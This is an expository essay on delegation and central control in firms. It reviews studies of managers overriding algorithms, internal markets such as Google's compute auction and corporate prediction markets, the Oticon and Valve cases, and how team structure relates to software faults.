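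Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their workers should have been better. Among recruiters at the same workplace with similar applicants, workers' stays were about 6 per cent shorter when the recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The test also helped less at workplaces where exceptions were common. It lengthened stays by 26 per cent at a workplace with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 per cent where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

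Nobody assigned discretion to recruiters at random, so this was not strictly an experiment. The records also show who was hired but not who turned down an offer, so a recruiter whose green applicants all took jobs elsewhere would wrongly seem to prefer yellows. Hoffman and colleagues got the same result when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

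They also compared applicants whom a recruiter had passed over one month and hired later with the applicants hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14 per cent longer than the red, and yellows stayed 12 per cent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 per cent longer, too small a difference to be sure of. In the quarter of cases with figures for output per hour, recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers, so they do not seem to have been giving up longer stays for speed.

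The recruiters could have been biased toward people like themselves or too confident in their own interviews, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The results also don't show that the companies should have banned exceptions, since a recruiter who rarely overrules the test may have good reasons when they do. Hoffman and colleagues warn that strict limits could also demoralize recruiters and waste what the better ones know.

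### Merchants and fashion managers

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a retailer of spare car parts that used software to help decide which parts its shops should stock. Its merchants could override the software. For each part, the researchers randomly assigned shops to follow either the software or the merchants. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent.

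The average combines opposite results for new and old products. Merchants did better than the software with parts whose sales were still growing, and worse with parts whose sales had levelled off or begun to fall. This is probably because the software has little sales history to learn from when a part is new, while a merchant may know which car models are about to need it. After several years, most of what the merchant knew has shown up in the sales figures. Acemoglu and colleagues described something similar with new technology.

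The fashion retailer Zalando let researchers block its managers' decisions on a much larger scale. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando's algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Category managers, whose category may be as narrow as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace that discount with a deeper one. They follow trends that don't appear in the algorithm's data, but they apply the same discount to a product in every country.

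At Zalando, it is hard to say whether the manager or the algorithm is the local decision-maker, because the manager is closer to the product and the algorithm is closer to the country. When the researchers blocked the managers' discounts, prices for the same product varied more between countries, as they would between shops if a retail chain stopped charging the same price in all of them.

In the first experiment, which lasted 15 days, the researchers took the half of the managers' discounts that a forecast rated worst for profit and blocked them for a random set of products. Prices rose by 30 per cent and revenue fell by 60 per cent, but profit rose by 237 per cent. The rise in profit looks dramatic because it starts from a low base, as some of these products had been losing money at the managers' prices.

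The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and blocked discounts regardless of their forecast. On the products the managers had wanted to discount, revenue fell by 38 per cent and profit showed no clear change overall. The effect on profit again differed by forecast. Blocking discounts with forecasts in the better half reduced profit, while blocking those in the worse half seems to have raised it, though this time the gain was not statistically significant.

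Huelden and colleagues conclude that Zalando should use the forecast to block the bad discounts and allow the good ones. Headquarters would then keep a veto, which usually backfires in Dessein's theory of delegation. The managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to tailor their proposals to it, but they might start to if the veto became permanent. Two weeks is also too short to show what happened to the unsold clothes, and clearing stock is often the reason for a discount.

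### Students as division managers

In all these cases, one person's decision made little difference to anyone else's. Laboratory experiments can add interdependence by having volunteers play managers whose choices have to fit together and paying them according to the result.

In *Communication and Behavior in Organizations* (2019), Piotr Evdokimov and Umberto Garfagnini ran an experiment based on the two-division problem that Alonso and colleagues had modelled. Division managers made the decisions in some groups and a central manager made them in others, and the managers could exchange messages. The messages were about as informative as the theory predicted, but people used them badly. Division managers who made the decisions adapted too little to their own divisions' needs, while central managers coordinated the divisions less well than they should have. Both mistakes disappeared when there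 was no uncertainty about what each division needed.

Each arrangement fell short at the thing it is supposed to be good at. The models do not predict this because they assume people always make the best use of what they hear. The mistake at the centre matters because a real head office usually justifies making a decision itself by promising better coordination.

Jordi Brandts and David Cooper got a more encouraging result for central control in *Managerial Leadership, Truth-Telling, and Efficient Coordination*. Two agents knew the circumstances and always wanted opposite things, while a manager who didn't know the circumstances wanted the largest total payoff for the group. They varied whether the manager or the agents decided, and whether participants could exchange free text, only fixed-format messages, or no messages. The agents easily matched each other's choices but had trouble matching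 on the choice that suited the circumstances. On average, groups did better than they would have with a safe choice that needed no private knowledge, but only when the manager decided and all three could chat freely.

The combination worked because the agents rarely lied in an open conversation, even though they had reason to. If people are more honest in conversation than Dessein's theory assumes, a head office may learn more from a meeting than from a form, and would have less need to delegate. Relying on this would be unwise when a division's annual budget depends on the answer.

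### What the person on the spot added

The field studies differ in what the local person knew that the centre did not, whose interests that person served, and whether the task was changing.

| Decision | Extra local knowledge | Whose interests | Task | Result of local discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public purchasing in Punjab | Suppliers and their prices | Partly the officer's own, but the monitor had interests too | Stable | Lower prices |
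| Investment by Indian state companies | Costs and market conditions | The company's growth, ahead of dividends and housing | Changing over a decade | Higher output, no clear gain in productivity |
| Hiring for simple service jobs | Impressions from interviews | Possibly the recruiter's own tastes | Stable | Shorter stays |
| Stocking new car parts | Early signs of demand | Presumably the retailer's | Changing | Higher profit |
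| Stocking older car parts | Little beyond the sales records | Presumably the retailer's | Stable | Lower profit |
| Fashion discounts | Current trends | The company's, with some distrust of the algorithm | Changing fast | Higher or lower profit, depending on the discount |

The car parts study is the cleanest test of stability, because merchants at one retailer made the same kind of decision about both kinds of part. Its results fit well with Hayek's claim that economic problems arise from change. That claim doesn't explain the Punjab results, where local discretion helped even though the task was extremely stable.

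The results seem to differ because of what the centre contributed. The monitors in Punjab added a check on the paperwork and, often, a delay, but they knew no better than the officers what the goods should cost. The hiring test used a pattern drawn from many earlier workers, which no recruiter could have seen from their own interviews. Once someone has worked out that pattern, it is general knowledge in Jensen and Meckling's sense. Whether a local manager does better than the centre therefore depends a good deal on whether the centre provides a good forecast or only a slow official's review.

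Conflicting aims matter too, but these studies show less clearly how much, because none of them varied people's aims while keeping their knowledge the same. The test of performance pay in Punjab comes closest, and the effect of that pay depended on the monitor. In India, the managers' different aims explain much of the change, and whether it was an improvement depends on whether one judges it for the company, its customers or an employee hoping for a house.

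### From stationery to software

A retailer can compare software with merchants because it makes thousands of similar stocking decisions and soon finds out how each one went. A software company may choose its main database once in ten years. It can't repeat that choice often enough to learn from a randomized experiment, and there are too few similar cases for a forecast to do better than the engineers. The studies of hiring and stocking apply more to the routine parts of engineering, such as predicting how many servers a team will need or deciding which fault reports to look at first. In that work, a central forecast could well beat an engineer's hunch, at least for a product that has been running for a while.

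Hoffman and colleagues are cautious about extending their result. The workers they studied did one simple task alone, and the recruiters didn't supervise the people they hired, so the recruiters had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect a manager's private judgment to be worth more when the work is skilled and complex. They cite research by Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who found that expert reviewers of scientific proposals pick up signs of quality that don't appear in CVs and other measurable facts. Choosing an engineer, or an engineering project, is probably more like judging a scientific proposal than like hiring for data entry.

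The Indian boards' decisions were more like those of a division head who wants to build a new data centre. But a ministry that wants housing and dividends disagrees with its companies more than most head offices do with their divisions.

The larger gap in the field studies is that they left out most of the interdependence. A clerk in Lahore who buys cheaper paper does no harm to a clerk in Multan, but an engineer who changes a shared piece of software can stop another team's work the same afternoon. The laboratory studies included interdependence, but by making the local knowledge trivial. The experimenter has already written down each volunteer's private information, and the only obstacle to passing it on is a reason to lie. An engineer with no reason to lie may still be unable to explain why a design worries her, and a longer conversation with headquarters might not help.

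## Company cases: internal markets and firms with few bosses

Prices let people act on knowledge they cannot explain. An engineer who can't say why a design worries her can still refuse to pay for it out of her team's budget, or bet that the project will be late. If people use such knowledge through prices outside firms, a company might get the same benefit by setting up markets among its departments. Some companies have tried this, and a few have gone further and removed most of their managers.

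### Losing the outside price

The American economist Murray Rothbard (1962) argued in *Man, Economy, and State* that when a product has no outside market, any price a firm gives it is "only an arbitrary symbol". Klein (1996) used this argument in *Economic Calculation and the Limits of Organization* to explain why firms stop growing.

Suppose a phone maker has its own chip division. A phone sells for $100, the chip costs $45 to make, and everything else costs $52, so the company earns $3 on each phone. To find out which division earns it, headquarters has to put a price on the chip.

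| Price of the chip | Chip division | Phone division | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $49.50 (cost plus 10 per cent) | +$4.50 | −$1.50 | +$3 |
| $40 (an outside supplier's price) | −$5 | +$8 | +$3 |

With the first price, headquarters would want to expand the chip division and cut back on phones. With the second, it would see that the company should stop making chips, buy them for $40 and earn $8 on each phone. If nobody else made the chip, headquarters could use only the first row.

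This is Mises's objection to socialism, which differs from Hayek's. Even if everyone at the phone company reports their costs honestly and on time, headquarters still won't know what the chip is worth. Klein points out that Soviet planners could look up world prices, much as a firm looks up outside prices. Rothbard concluded that no firm can do well once it is both the only maker and the only user of something it needs.

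This limit on firm size is fairly loose, because one other producer is enough to provide a price. "Arbitrary" also seems too strong, since the phone maker still knows that it earns $3 a phone and could ask a chip manufacturer for a quote. Klein expects the problem to be worst for innovative firms, which use the most parts that nobody else makes. He found little research, however, on whether firms with market-based internal prices do better.

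Tyler Cowen and David Parker took nearly the opposite view in *Markets in the Firm* (1997). They thought manufacturers were moving from long runs of standard goods to short runs of varied ones, and that temporary, largely self-governing teams would handle this better than a hierarchy. Foss quotes their view that firms and markets "do not differ substantially in kind" in *Economic Organization in the Knowledge Economy* (2001). If they are right, a firm can use prices wherever prices help. Foss replies, following Mises, that people who don't own the assets are only playing at markets. He adds that the parts of a firm depend on one another, which limits how many market features it can adopt.

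### Google's auction of computing capacity

Google once set its engineering teams' computing quotas by hand. Some of its clusters, large groups of machines in one place, became crowded while others stood partly idle. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which Google gave the teams budgets in internal dollars and let them buy and sell long-term quotas of processors, memory and disk.

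Before each auction, Google set a starting price for every resource in every cluster by multiplying its real cost by a weight. The weight was above 1 where the resource was overused and at most 1 where it was underused. It rose steeply between, say, 80 and 99 per cent use but hardly rose between 15 and 40 per cent, because Google had no reason to move teams from one quiet cluster to another.

Each team then listed one or more bundles that would suit it equally well, such as the same mix of processors, memory and disk in either of two clusters, and the most it would pay. A team with capacity to sell entered the least it would accept. A program bid for each team by choosing its cheapest acceptable bundle, or nothing if that bundle cost more than the team's limit. Wherever teams wanted more than was on offer, the program raised the price and reran the bidding until there were no shortages. All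 buyers of a given resource in a given cluster paid the same price per unit.

For example, suppose the software company auctions 20 servers in a crowded data centre and 100 in a quiet one, with starting prices of $15 and $6 per server per week. Team A wants 20 servers in either centre and would pay up to $300 in total. Team B needs 20 in the crowded centre and would pay up to $500. Team C wants 15 there and would pay up to $270. The program places Team A in the quiet centre for $120. Teams B and C together want 35 servers in the crowded centre, which has only 20, so the price there rises. Team C can just afford its 15 servers at $18 each, but it drops out at $19, and Team B gets its 20 for $380.

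Team C can now see that 15 servers in the quiet centre would have cost it only $90. Since it was willing to pay $270, it should move if rewriting its software to run there costs less than the equivalent of $180 a week. The team's engineers can estimate that cost much better than headquarters can, and nobody has to ask them for it.

Google's procedure is close to Lange's trial and error, but much faster. The teams stated in advance how they would respond to any price, so a computer could run all the rounds. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes. Prices then stayed fixed until the next auction, so the scheme would not have helped a team that ran short before then.

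Google had run six auctions over several months when Stokely and colleagues wrote their paper. Most bids were for capacity in underused clusters, and most offers to sell came from overused ones. Several large teams sold their capacity in the most expensive clusters and moved. Others paid a large premium to keep growing where they were, presumably because moving would have cost them even more. Headquarters would have struggled to tell these two groups apart, since every team has reason to say it can't move.

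The teams also learned to bid. Over three successive auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.9 to 0.3 to 0.1 per cent. Some teams learned to profit from price changes between auctions, so Google redesigned its internal budgeting to discourage hoarding and inflated estimates.

Stokely and colleagues, nearly all of them Google employees, report a significant improvement in the use of machines but give no before-and-after figure. They had no comparison group and did not count the time engineers spent bidding and moving. Still, the auction is a good answer to Rothbard. No outside market sold space in Google's crowded clusters, yet the prices were not arbitrary, because teams had to give up other things to pay them.

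The auction left headquarters with one large decision, how many dollars to give each team. A team working on a doomed product could outbid a team working on a promising one if it had a bigger budget. The auction used what teams knew about moving their software, but headquarters still had to judge which products mattered, as AI laboratories must when they divide up their chips.

Such markets have had trouble lasting. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues noted in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that researchers revived the idea every few years, but it did not catch on. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* (AuYoung, Chun and colleagues, 2007) describes two working auctions in which some users could not accept the uncertainty of bidding, so the designers let them buy immediately at a higher price.

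### Betting on deadlines and sales

In a prediction market, people trade securities that pay out if a certain event happens. If a security pays $1 when a product launches on time and trades at 60 cents, the traders together put the chance of an on-time launch at about 60 per cent. An engineer who doubts the deadline can sell without giving a reason.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed firm. Their 2013 draft had identified the third firm as Koch Industries, an American conglomerate that refines oil and makes chemicals and paper. Google let all its employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford asked staff with relevant expertise to predict weekly car sales and which new features focus groups would like. Koch had 57 hand-picked employees predict economic figures, commodity prices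 and political events. The prizes were small. Google offered about $10,000 a quarter, and Koch only published a ranking.

The table gives the markets' average squared error relative to the experts', as reported in Cowgill and Zitzewitz's draft.

| Market | Expert forecast | Market's squared error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | Official sales forecast | 26% lower | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for products | Ranges set by an expert, often the product manager | 27% lower | 0.00004 |
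| Koch, economic figures | Ranges set by an expert | 8% lower | 0.002 |
| Koch, economic figures | A single over-or-under line | 9% lower | 0.002 |

Ford's result is the most impressive but also the least statistically certain. Ford's forecasters had long experience and their forecasts mattered for production, whereas the experts at Google and Koch may have spent little time on theirs. Few of Ford's traders could see the official forecast, so they were not just copying it. The best forecast combined the two, with a weight of 0.38 on the expert's and 0.67 on the market's, so the expert still knew something the traders didn't.

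The traders had biases too. At Google, they put the chance that projects would finish on schedule about 24 percentage points too high, but showed no clear optimism about demand. People working on a project and their friends tended to bet on its success, while programmers in general bet against such optimism and earned better returns. At Ford, traders badly overrated features that had lukewarm support among employees. The biases at Google and in Ford's sales markets faded as traders gained experience and the less successful ones stopped trading.

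An earlier study of Google's market, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that people who sat within a few feet of one another made very similar trades. If opinions about a project spread mostly between people who sit close together, a market open to the whole company can combine views that would otherwise remain separate.

A company could shut down its market even if the forecasts were good. At Google, a senior executive told a company meeting that traders had correctly predicted for six quarters that management would miss a particular hiring goal, and that management had now changed its plans. It met the goal that quarter. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast trouble with a project. The managers may already have known about the trouble,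 worried about creating inside information, or preferred that nobody measure a failing project too early. Jensen and Meckling's assumption that there is no agency problem at the top of a firm looks doubtful in these cases.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution reported the results under the title *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). The economist Robin Hanson objected that whether the markets worked depends on what "worked" means. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that the companies had discontinued their markets. According to Schwartz (2024), Google abandoned its market in 2011 and revived the idea in 2020, when employees again made plenty of predictions but decision-makers found them hard to use.

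### Koch's market-based management

Koch Industries says its whole way of running a business applies market principles, and calls this approach market-based management. Its head, Charles Koch, described it in *The Science of Success* (2007). Pongracic, in *The Creative Response in Firms*, quotes him as saying that he wants the best-informed people to decide, with some allowance for what else they could be doing, and that he expects decision rights to shift as people prove good or bad at using them. Superiors still assign these rights, so the system resembles Jensen and Meckling's firm more than a market.

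That is the company's account of itself. Koch is privately owned and has grown enormously, but its growth can't show how much the system contributed, because nobody can see how Koch would have done without it. The prediction markets are the best outside evidence but cover only a small part of the system. Their forecasts were accurate and almost free of bias. A manager in strategic planning ran them for selected staff, mostly on events outside the company. They show that Koch could pool its experts' opinions, but not that a refinery ran better when its operators made more decisions. The manager who set them up also believed that trading cured people of overconfidence and improved everything else the team did, but nobody seems to have tested this.

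### Oticon's spaghetti

The Danish hearing-aid maker Oticon copied the freedom of a market but not its prices. Foss (2001) describes the case in *Selective Intervention and Internal Hybrids*, using company records, earlier studies and interviews. Oticon's share of the world market fell from 15 per cent in 1979 to 7 per cent in 1987. Lars Kolind became chief executive in 1988 and began by centralizing so thoroughly that he approved even trivial expenses himself. This cut costs, but he did not think it would produce new hearing aids.

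In August 1991 Kolind moved the head office into a new building and abolished its departments. Employees had no fixed desks and chose their own projects from an electronic notice board. At first he required everyone to take on at least three jobs, including some outside their own field. Anyone could propose a project, and project leaders ran their teams as they liked and negotiated salaries. Kolind called it the spaghetti organization. But he and three others sat on a committee that had to approve each project and reviewed it every three months.

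Oticon soon revived work on in-the-ear hearing aids that it had begun in 1979 and then shelved. Someone inside the company had known about this work all along, so the revival is a fairly clear case of a firm making better use of knowledge it already had. Oticon also halved its development time and had launched 15 new products by 1993.

The weaknesses took longer to appear. About 70 projects were running at any time, but the committee kept records of only the 10 to 20 largest. Nobody added up the hours employees had promised, and they joined more projects than they had time for. Project leaders also poached staff from one another. In a market, a busy engineer's price would have risen until some projects stopped trying to hire her, but Oticon had no such price. Some teams kept useful knowledge to themselves because they were competing for staff and the committee's favour.

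After approving projects, the committee often stopped them or changed who worked on them. At a 1995 meeting announced as "Take shots at top management!", frustrated employees complained that the company was better at starting projects than finishing them and that interruptions seemed arbitrary. From 1996, Oticon introduced more managers and a more conventional structure. A central group started most projects and appointed their leaders, but took great care not to interfere with projects after approving them.

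Oticon's accounts do not show which structure was better. Sales doubled between 1991 and 1995, from 477 to 940 million kroner, and doubled again by 1999, after the retreat. The profit margin was 12 per cent in 1995 and 18 per cent in 1999. Some of the later growth may have come from products developed under the spaghetti organization, or from companies that Oticon's parent bought.

### A promise the manager can break

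Foss thinks Oticon could have fixed the overbooking by limiting everyone to two projects. He mostly blames a problem that the economist Oliver Williamson had described. In theory, a large firm can match a group of small firms by leaving its units alone and stepping in only when that helps. But a manager only lends decision rights to employees, and no court will stop her from taking them back. Employees who expect this have less reason to work hard on a project that she may cancel.

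Even if the committee was right about every project it stopped, each intervention discouraged people on other projects. Kolind believed the committee often knew more than the teams about a project's prospects, and he may have been right. According to Foss, his mistake was to promise employees a freedom he did not intend to respect.

A manager can sometimes keep such a promise to protect her reputation, as George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy showed in a model that Foss draws on. Suppose a team that trusts her makes an extra effort worth $100,000 a year to the company, after subtracting losses from the bad projects it carries out. She could save $400,000 by cancelling one bad project, but the team would never trust her again. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the team's future trust is worth $100,000 ÷ 0.10 = $1 million, so she should let the project run. At 30 per cent, the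 rate Oticon used to judge its projects, that trust is worth only $333,000, and she will cancel. She will also cancel at 10 per cent if she expects to leave in three years, because three years of trust are worth only about $249,000 to her.

Pongracic thinks Foss is too pessimistic and points to Aghion and Tirole's argument that a boss can make a promise credible by staying too ignorant to interfere. That would have been hard for Kolind, who met with each project every three months. A firm can also sell the unit, which gives its managers rights that nobody can take back, but it then loses the power to coordinate. Oticon eventually delegated less and interfered less with what it did delegate. This fits Foss's explanation well, but the new structure also fixed the overbooking, so we can't tell from this case which problem mattered more.

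### Valve without managers

Valve, the American company that makes the *Half-Life* games and runs the online game shop Steam, went further than Oticon, at least on paper. According to its handbook for new employees, which became public in 2012, nobody reported to anybody else. Employees chose their own projects and wheeled their desks over to the teams working on them. They ranked one another's contributions to help set pay.

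Jeri Ellsworth, a hardware engineer whom Valve dismissed in 2013, described the company differently in a podcast interview that year. She said it had a hidden layer of powerful management and "felt a lot like high school", with popular people who had acquired power. Her team struggled to hire because long-serving employees rejected candidates who didn't fit in. Rich Geldreich, a programmer who had also left Valve, later wrote that newcomers to such self-organizing firms needed a powerful insider to protect them.

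Both had left, one of them against her will, and contented employees have less reason to speak out. But their accounts are plausible, because what Aghion and Tirole call real authority can survive the removal of titles. If a project can succeed only when respected colleagues join it, those colleagues can make it fail by staying away. Employees at Oticon in 1995 knew which managers to shout at, but informal power can be harder to challenge because it may be unclear who holds it.

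### Why these firms are famous

A single company can prove that something is possible. Google's teams revealed through their bids how costly it was for them to move, and Oticon developed new products with hardly any middle managers. Cases can also show how an arrangement breaks down, as when Oticon's committee kept interrupting projects it had approved. But they can't show how often other companies would get either result if they tried the same thing.

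Famous cases are a particularly poor guide to how well firms work with few bosses, because firms usually become famous only after they succeed. A company that dismissed its managers and went bankrupt a year later would have attracted little attention. Valve also takes a share of other publishers' sales on Steam, so it can afford unfinished projects that would ruin a smaller studio. A firm can also stay famous for a structure it has begun to abandon. Foss found that studies published in 1999 and 2000 still presented Oticon's "spaghetti organization" as a lasting success without mentioning that the company had begun to abandon it in 1996.

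More ordinary companies changed less. Pongracic cites a study by Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf of over 300 large American firms. Between 1986 and 1998, the average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 to 8.2, and the number of positions between the chief executive and the division heads fell by more than a quarter. Pongracic takes this as evidence of delegation, and a chief executive with more direct subordinates does have less time for each. But having fewer managers in between also makes it easier for the chief executive to interfere in the divisions.

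## Software development: code structure, team structure and central approval

Valve's programmers could choose their own projects, but their code still had to work together. If programmers write two parts of a program with conflicting assumptions, the program can crash. Software is a harder test of Hayek's argument than buying stationery or discounting clothes because programmers' knowledge is hard to pass on and the parts they write depend heavily on each other.

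The people who last changed a piece of software hold much of the knowledge about it. They know why an odd-looking line is there and which bug it fixed, and they rarely write all of this down. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, measured how much experience carried over from one version of Microsoft Windows to the next. On average, 31 engineers worked on each binary (a compiled program file) that Windows Vista inherited from earlier versions, and only two of them had worked on it for Windows Server 2003, the release before Vista. A third of Vista's engineers had written code for Windows XP or Server 2003, but 61 per cent reported to a manager who had done so, because Microsoft had promoted many of the earlier programmers, who took some of their local knowledge up the hierarchy with them.

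Dependencies between teams can also be hard to notice. If Team A renames a field in the customer records, Team B's invoices may go out blank. Team A can't see the problem in its own code, and Team B doesn't know the field was renamed.

### Hiding decisions behind an interface

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas proposed a way to reduce how much programmers need to know about each other's work. He advised designers to list the decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and to assign each one to a single module, a part of the program for which one person or team is responsible. Other modules would not depend on how that team had decided, an approach programmers call information hiding. Other teams need to know only the module's interface, the set of requests they can make and the answers they can expect. Parnas expected projects to finish sooner because separate groups could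 work with little communication, according to Chidera's (2022) summary of his paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*.

For example, Team A's interface might let other teams ask how much a customer owes. Team A can then reorganize its tables or move the data to a new database without breaking Team B's invoices. Team B only has to understand that one request, not all of Team A's code.

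Like the price of tin in Hayek's example, an interface lets people act without knowing what lies behind it. But prices and interfaces deal with change in opposite ways. A price is useful because it moves when conditions change, while an interface is useful because it stays the same. It protects other teams only from the changes its designers foresaw. (In machine-learning systems, a change in the data can cause faults elsewhere even when no interface has changed.)

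An interface also doesn't show how scarce the resources behind it are. Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, argues that before two parties can trade, someone has to define what passes between them, count it and arrange payment. An interface defines what passes between teams, but usually doesn't count it or arrange payment. If Team B asks for every customer's balance once a second and Team A's servers become very slow, the interface looks the same as when the servers were idle. It doesn't show that the one engineer who understands the balance code is busy until March, either. Google's auction put a price on processors and disks, but not on that engineer's attention, so managers usually have to ration it by setting priorities.

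### Conway's law and Brooks's arithmetic

The American programmer Melvin Conway noticed that the structure of a system tends to copy the way its designers communicate. Two components can work together only if their designers have agreed how, so designers who never talk will produce components that don't work together. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his article because he had not proved his thesis. The magazine *Datamation* published it in 1968, and Fred Brooks later named the idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects.

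*How do committees invent?* (Chidera, 2022) also notes Conway's point that anyone who organizes a design team has already made some of the design decisions. A manager who divides a new product among four teams rules out designs that would need closer contact between those teams. Headquarters usually draws up the teams at the start, when it knows least about the technical problem, and may not realize that it is making a technical decision.

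MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak found evidence for Conway's law by comparing pairs of similar software products, one from a tightly connected organization and the other from a loosely connected one. In every pair, the loosely connected organization produced the more modular design. They measured how far a change in one component could spread to others, and found that products within a pair differed by a factor of up to eight.

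Brooks showed why a growing company soon can't avoid the problem by having everyone talk to everyone. Among n people there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people have 10 possible links and 50 people have 1,225. Dividing the 50 into ten teams of five leaves 100 links within teams and 45 pairs of teams. If one agreed interface is enough for each pair of teams, the total falls from 1,225 to 145.

Brooks's formula gives an upper limit on the number of communication links, since most pairs of engineers never need to speak. The 31 engineers on a typical inherited Vista binary had 465 possible links, and the hard part was knowing which pairs needed to talk.

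### Predicting faults from the organization chart

Nagappan and colleagues tested whether they could predict which Windows Vista binaries would fail from how Microsoft had organized the work on each one. They had records for 3,404 binaries, which contained over 50 million lines of code written by several thousand engineers.

Nagappan and colleagues used eight organizational measures, including how many engineers had changed a binary, how many of those had left the company, and how often anyone had edited it. Another measure was how far down the hierarchy they could find a manager whose staff had made at least three quarters of the edits. If one small group made 190 of 250 edits, the binary had a clear owner close to the work. If three divisions shared the edits equally, the only manager whose staff had made enough of them might be the head of the company. They expected more failures in binaries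 that many people had edited and nobody near the work owned.

They fitted a formula to a random two thirds of the binaries, used it to predict which of the rest would be failure-prone in the six months after release, and repeated this 50 times. They also built models from measures engineers more often use to predict faults. In the table, precision is the percentage of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the percentage of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

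| Information used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational measures | 86.2 | 84.0 |
| Amount of code changed | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3 | 66.0 |
| Dependencies between binaries | 74.4 | 69.9 |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8 | 54.4 |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8 | 62.9 |

For every 100 failure-prone binaries, the organizational model would find 84 and raise about 13 false alarms, while the model based on bugs found before release would find 63 and raise about 22.

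This does not prove that poor organization caused the failures. A difficult binary probably needs more engineers and would fail more often under any arrangement. The comparison is also less clean than it looks in the table, because the number of edits is included in both the organizational measures and the code-change model. All the data come from one product.

A head office can still use this result. It can count the people who have edited a binary without understanding the code, and no single team can see these counts for all of Windows. The head office could use them to decide where to send its testers, and leave the repairs to engineers who know the code.

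### Who needs to talk to whom

In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013) measured whether the right engineers talked to each other, which the number of engineers on a binary doesn't show. They studied two large projects, a data storage system built by 114 developers in eight teams and car software written by 380 developers in 37 teams at sites in Europe and India. In both projects, each component belonged to a single team.

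Cataldo and Herbsleb used the companies' own records to work out who needed to coordinate. If developers had often changed two files together, a change to one would probably affect the other, so the people working on the two files needed to be in touch. The table of coordination needs is TA × TD × TAᵀ, where TA records which developers changed which files, TD records how often each pair of files changed together, and TAᵀ is TA with its rows and columns swapped. They then calculated congruence, the share of the needed links that the organization provided.

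Suppose Ann works on the login file, Ben on the billing file and Carla on the reports file. Past changes have often involved login and billing together, or billing and reports, but never login and reports. So Ben needs to coordinate with both Ann and Carla, but they don't need to coordinate with each other. If Ann and Ben are on the same team and Carla is on another, the team structure provides one of the two needed links, so congruence is 50 per cent.

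Files had fewer faults when more of the needed links fell within teams. In the storage project, the estimated probability of a fault was 19 per cent lower at the highest congruence in the data (42 per cent) than at the lowest (16 per cent). In the car project, it was only 8 per cent lower at 89 per cent congruence than at 1 per cent. Developers also finished changes sooner when congruence was higher, though their experience mattered more. Harder changes may cross more team boundaries and take longer, but Cataldo and Herbsleb allowed for the number of files in each change, the teams' workload and the developers' experience.

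They also found that the teams fitted the code less well as the projects went on. In an average month, a developer on the storage system needed to coordinate with 27 others, three of whom were new since the month before. A developer on the car project needed to coordinate with 26, five of whom were new. An earlier study, *Identification of coordination requirements* (2006), had also found that these needs changed quickly and often extended beyond the team.

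A head office can't reorganize its teams every month to keep up, so it depends on developers to find the right people to talk to. In the storage project, 18 developers made half of the changes. Their work increasingly crossed team boundaries, and they became good at reaching the right colleagues through the company's chat and change-tracking systems. Most of the other developers never did. Headquarters could help them by running Cataldo and Herbsleb's calculation on its own records and sending each developer a list of colleagues to contact. But the calculation relies on files that have changed together before, so it would miss dependencies that a new feature creates.

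### When teams do not match the technology

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether the links between people match the links between the parts of what they make. Of the 50 studies that looked for this match within or between firms, 70 per cent found a strong match, 22 per cent a partial match and 8 per cent none. So Conway's law describes most firms, in car making and electronics as well as software.

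It is less clear whether firms should aim for a close match. Colfer and Baldwin also classified 64 studies of how well firms performed, some with more than one finding.

| Do the links between people match the technical links? | Firms did well | Firms did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 21 | 6 |
| Partly | 20 | 0 |
| No | 13 | 10 |

All ten failures in the bottom row came from dividing up the work too early. Chrysler, for example, gave a supplier a written specification for the windscreen wipers of the Jeep Cherokee. The supplier misunderstood parts of it, and the design failed. When the two companies started again, their engineers met in person and telephoned each other daily. An interface reduces the need for communication only after somebody has worked out what to put in it, which itself takes a lot of communication.

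A close match between a company's organization and its product's parts can also make it harder to see the value of new designs. Makers of photolithographic equipment, which prints circuits on chips, had organized themselves around the parts of their existing machines. They struggled to see the advantages of a machine that connected the parts differently, because nobody's job covered the connections.

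A partial match usually means that teams stick to their own tasks but learn about the work around them. This takes more time, since people learn things they may never use. The zero in the table probably makes a partial match look safer than it is because, as Colfer and Baldwin point out, management researchers tend to study successful firms. The same bias affects the literature on companies with few bosses.

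Open-source projects, which let anyone read and change the code, are the main exception to the rule. Ten of 18 studies found no match between the structure of the code and the structure of the group. On FreeBSD, a free operating system, developers in different parts of the world sometimes changed the same module on the same day.

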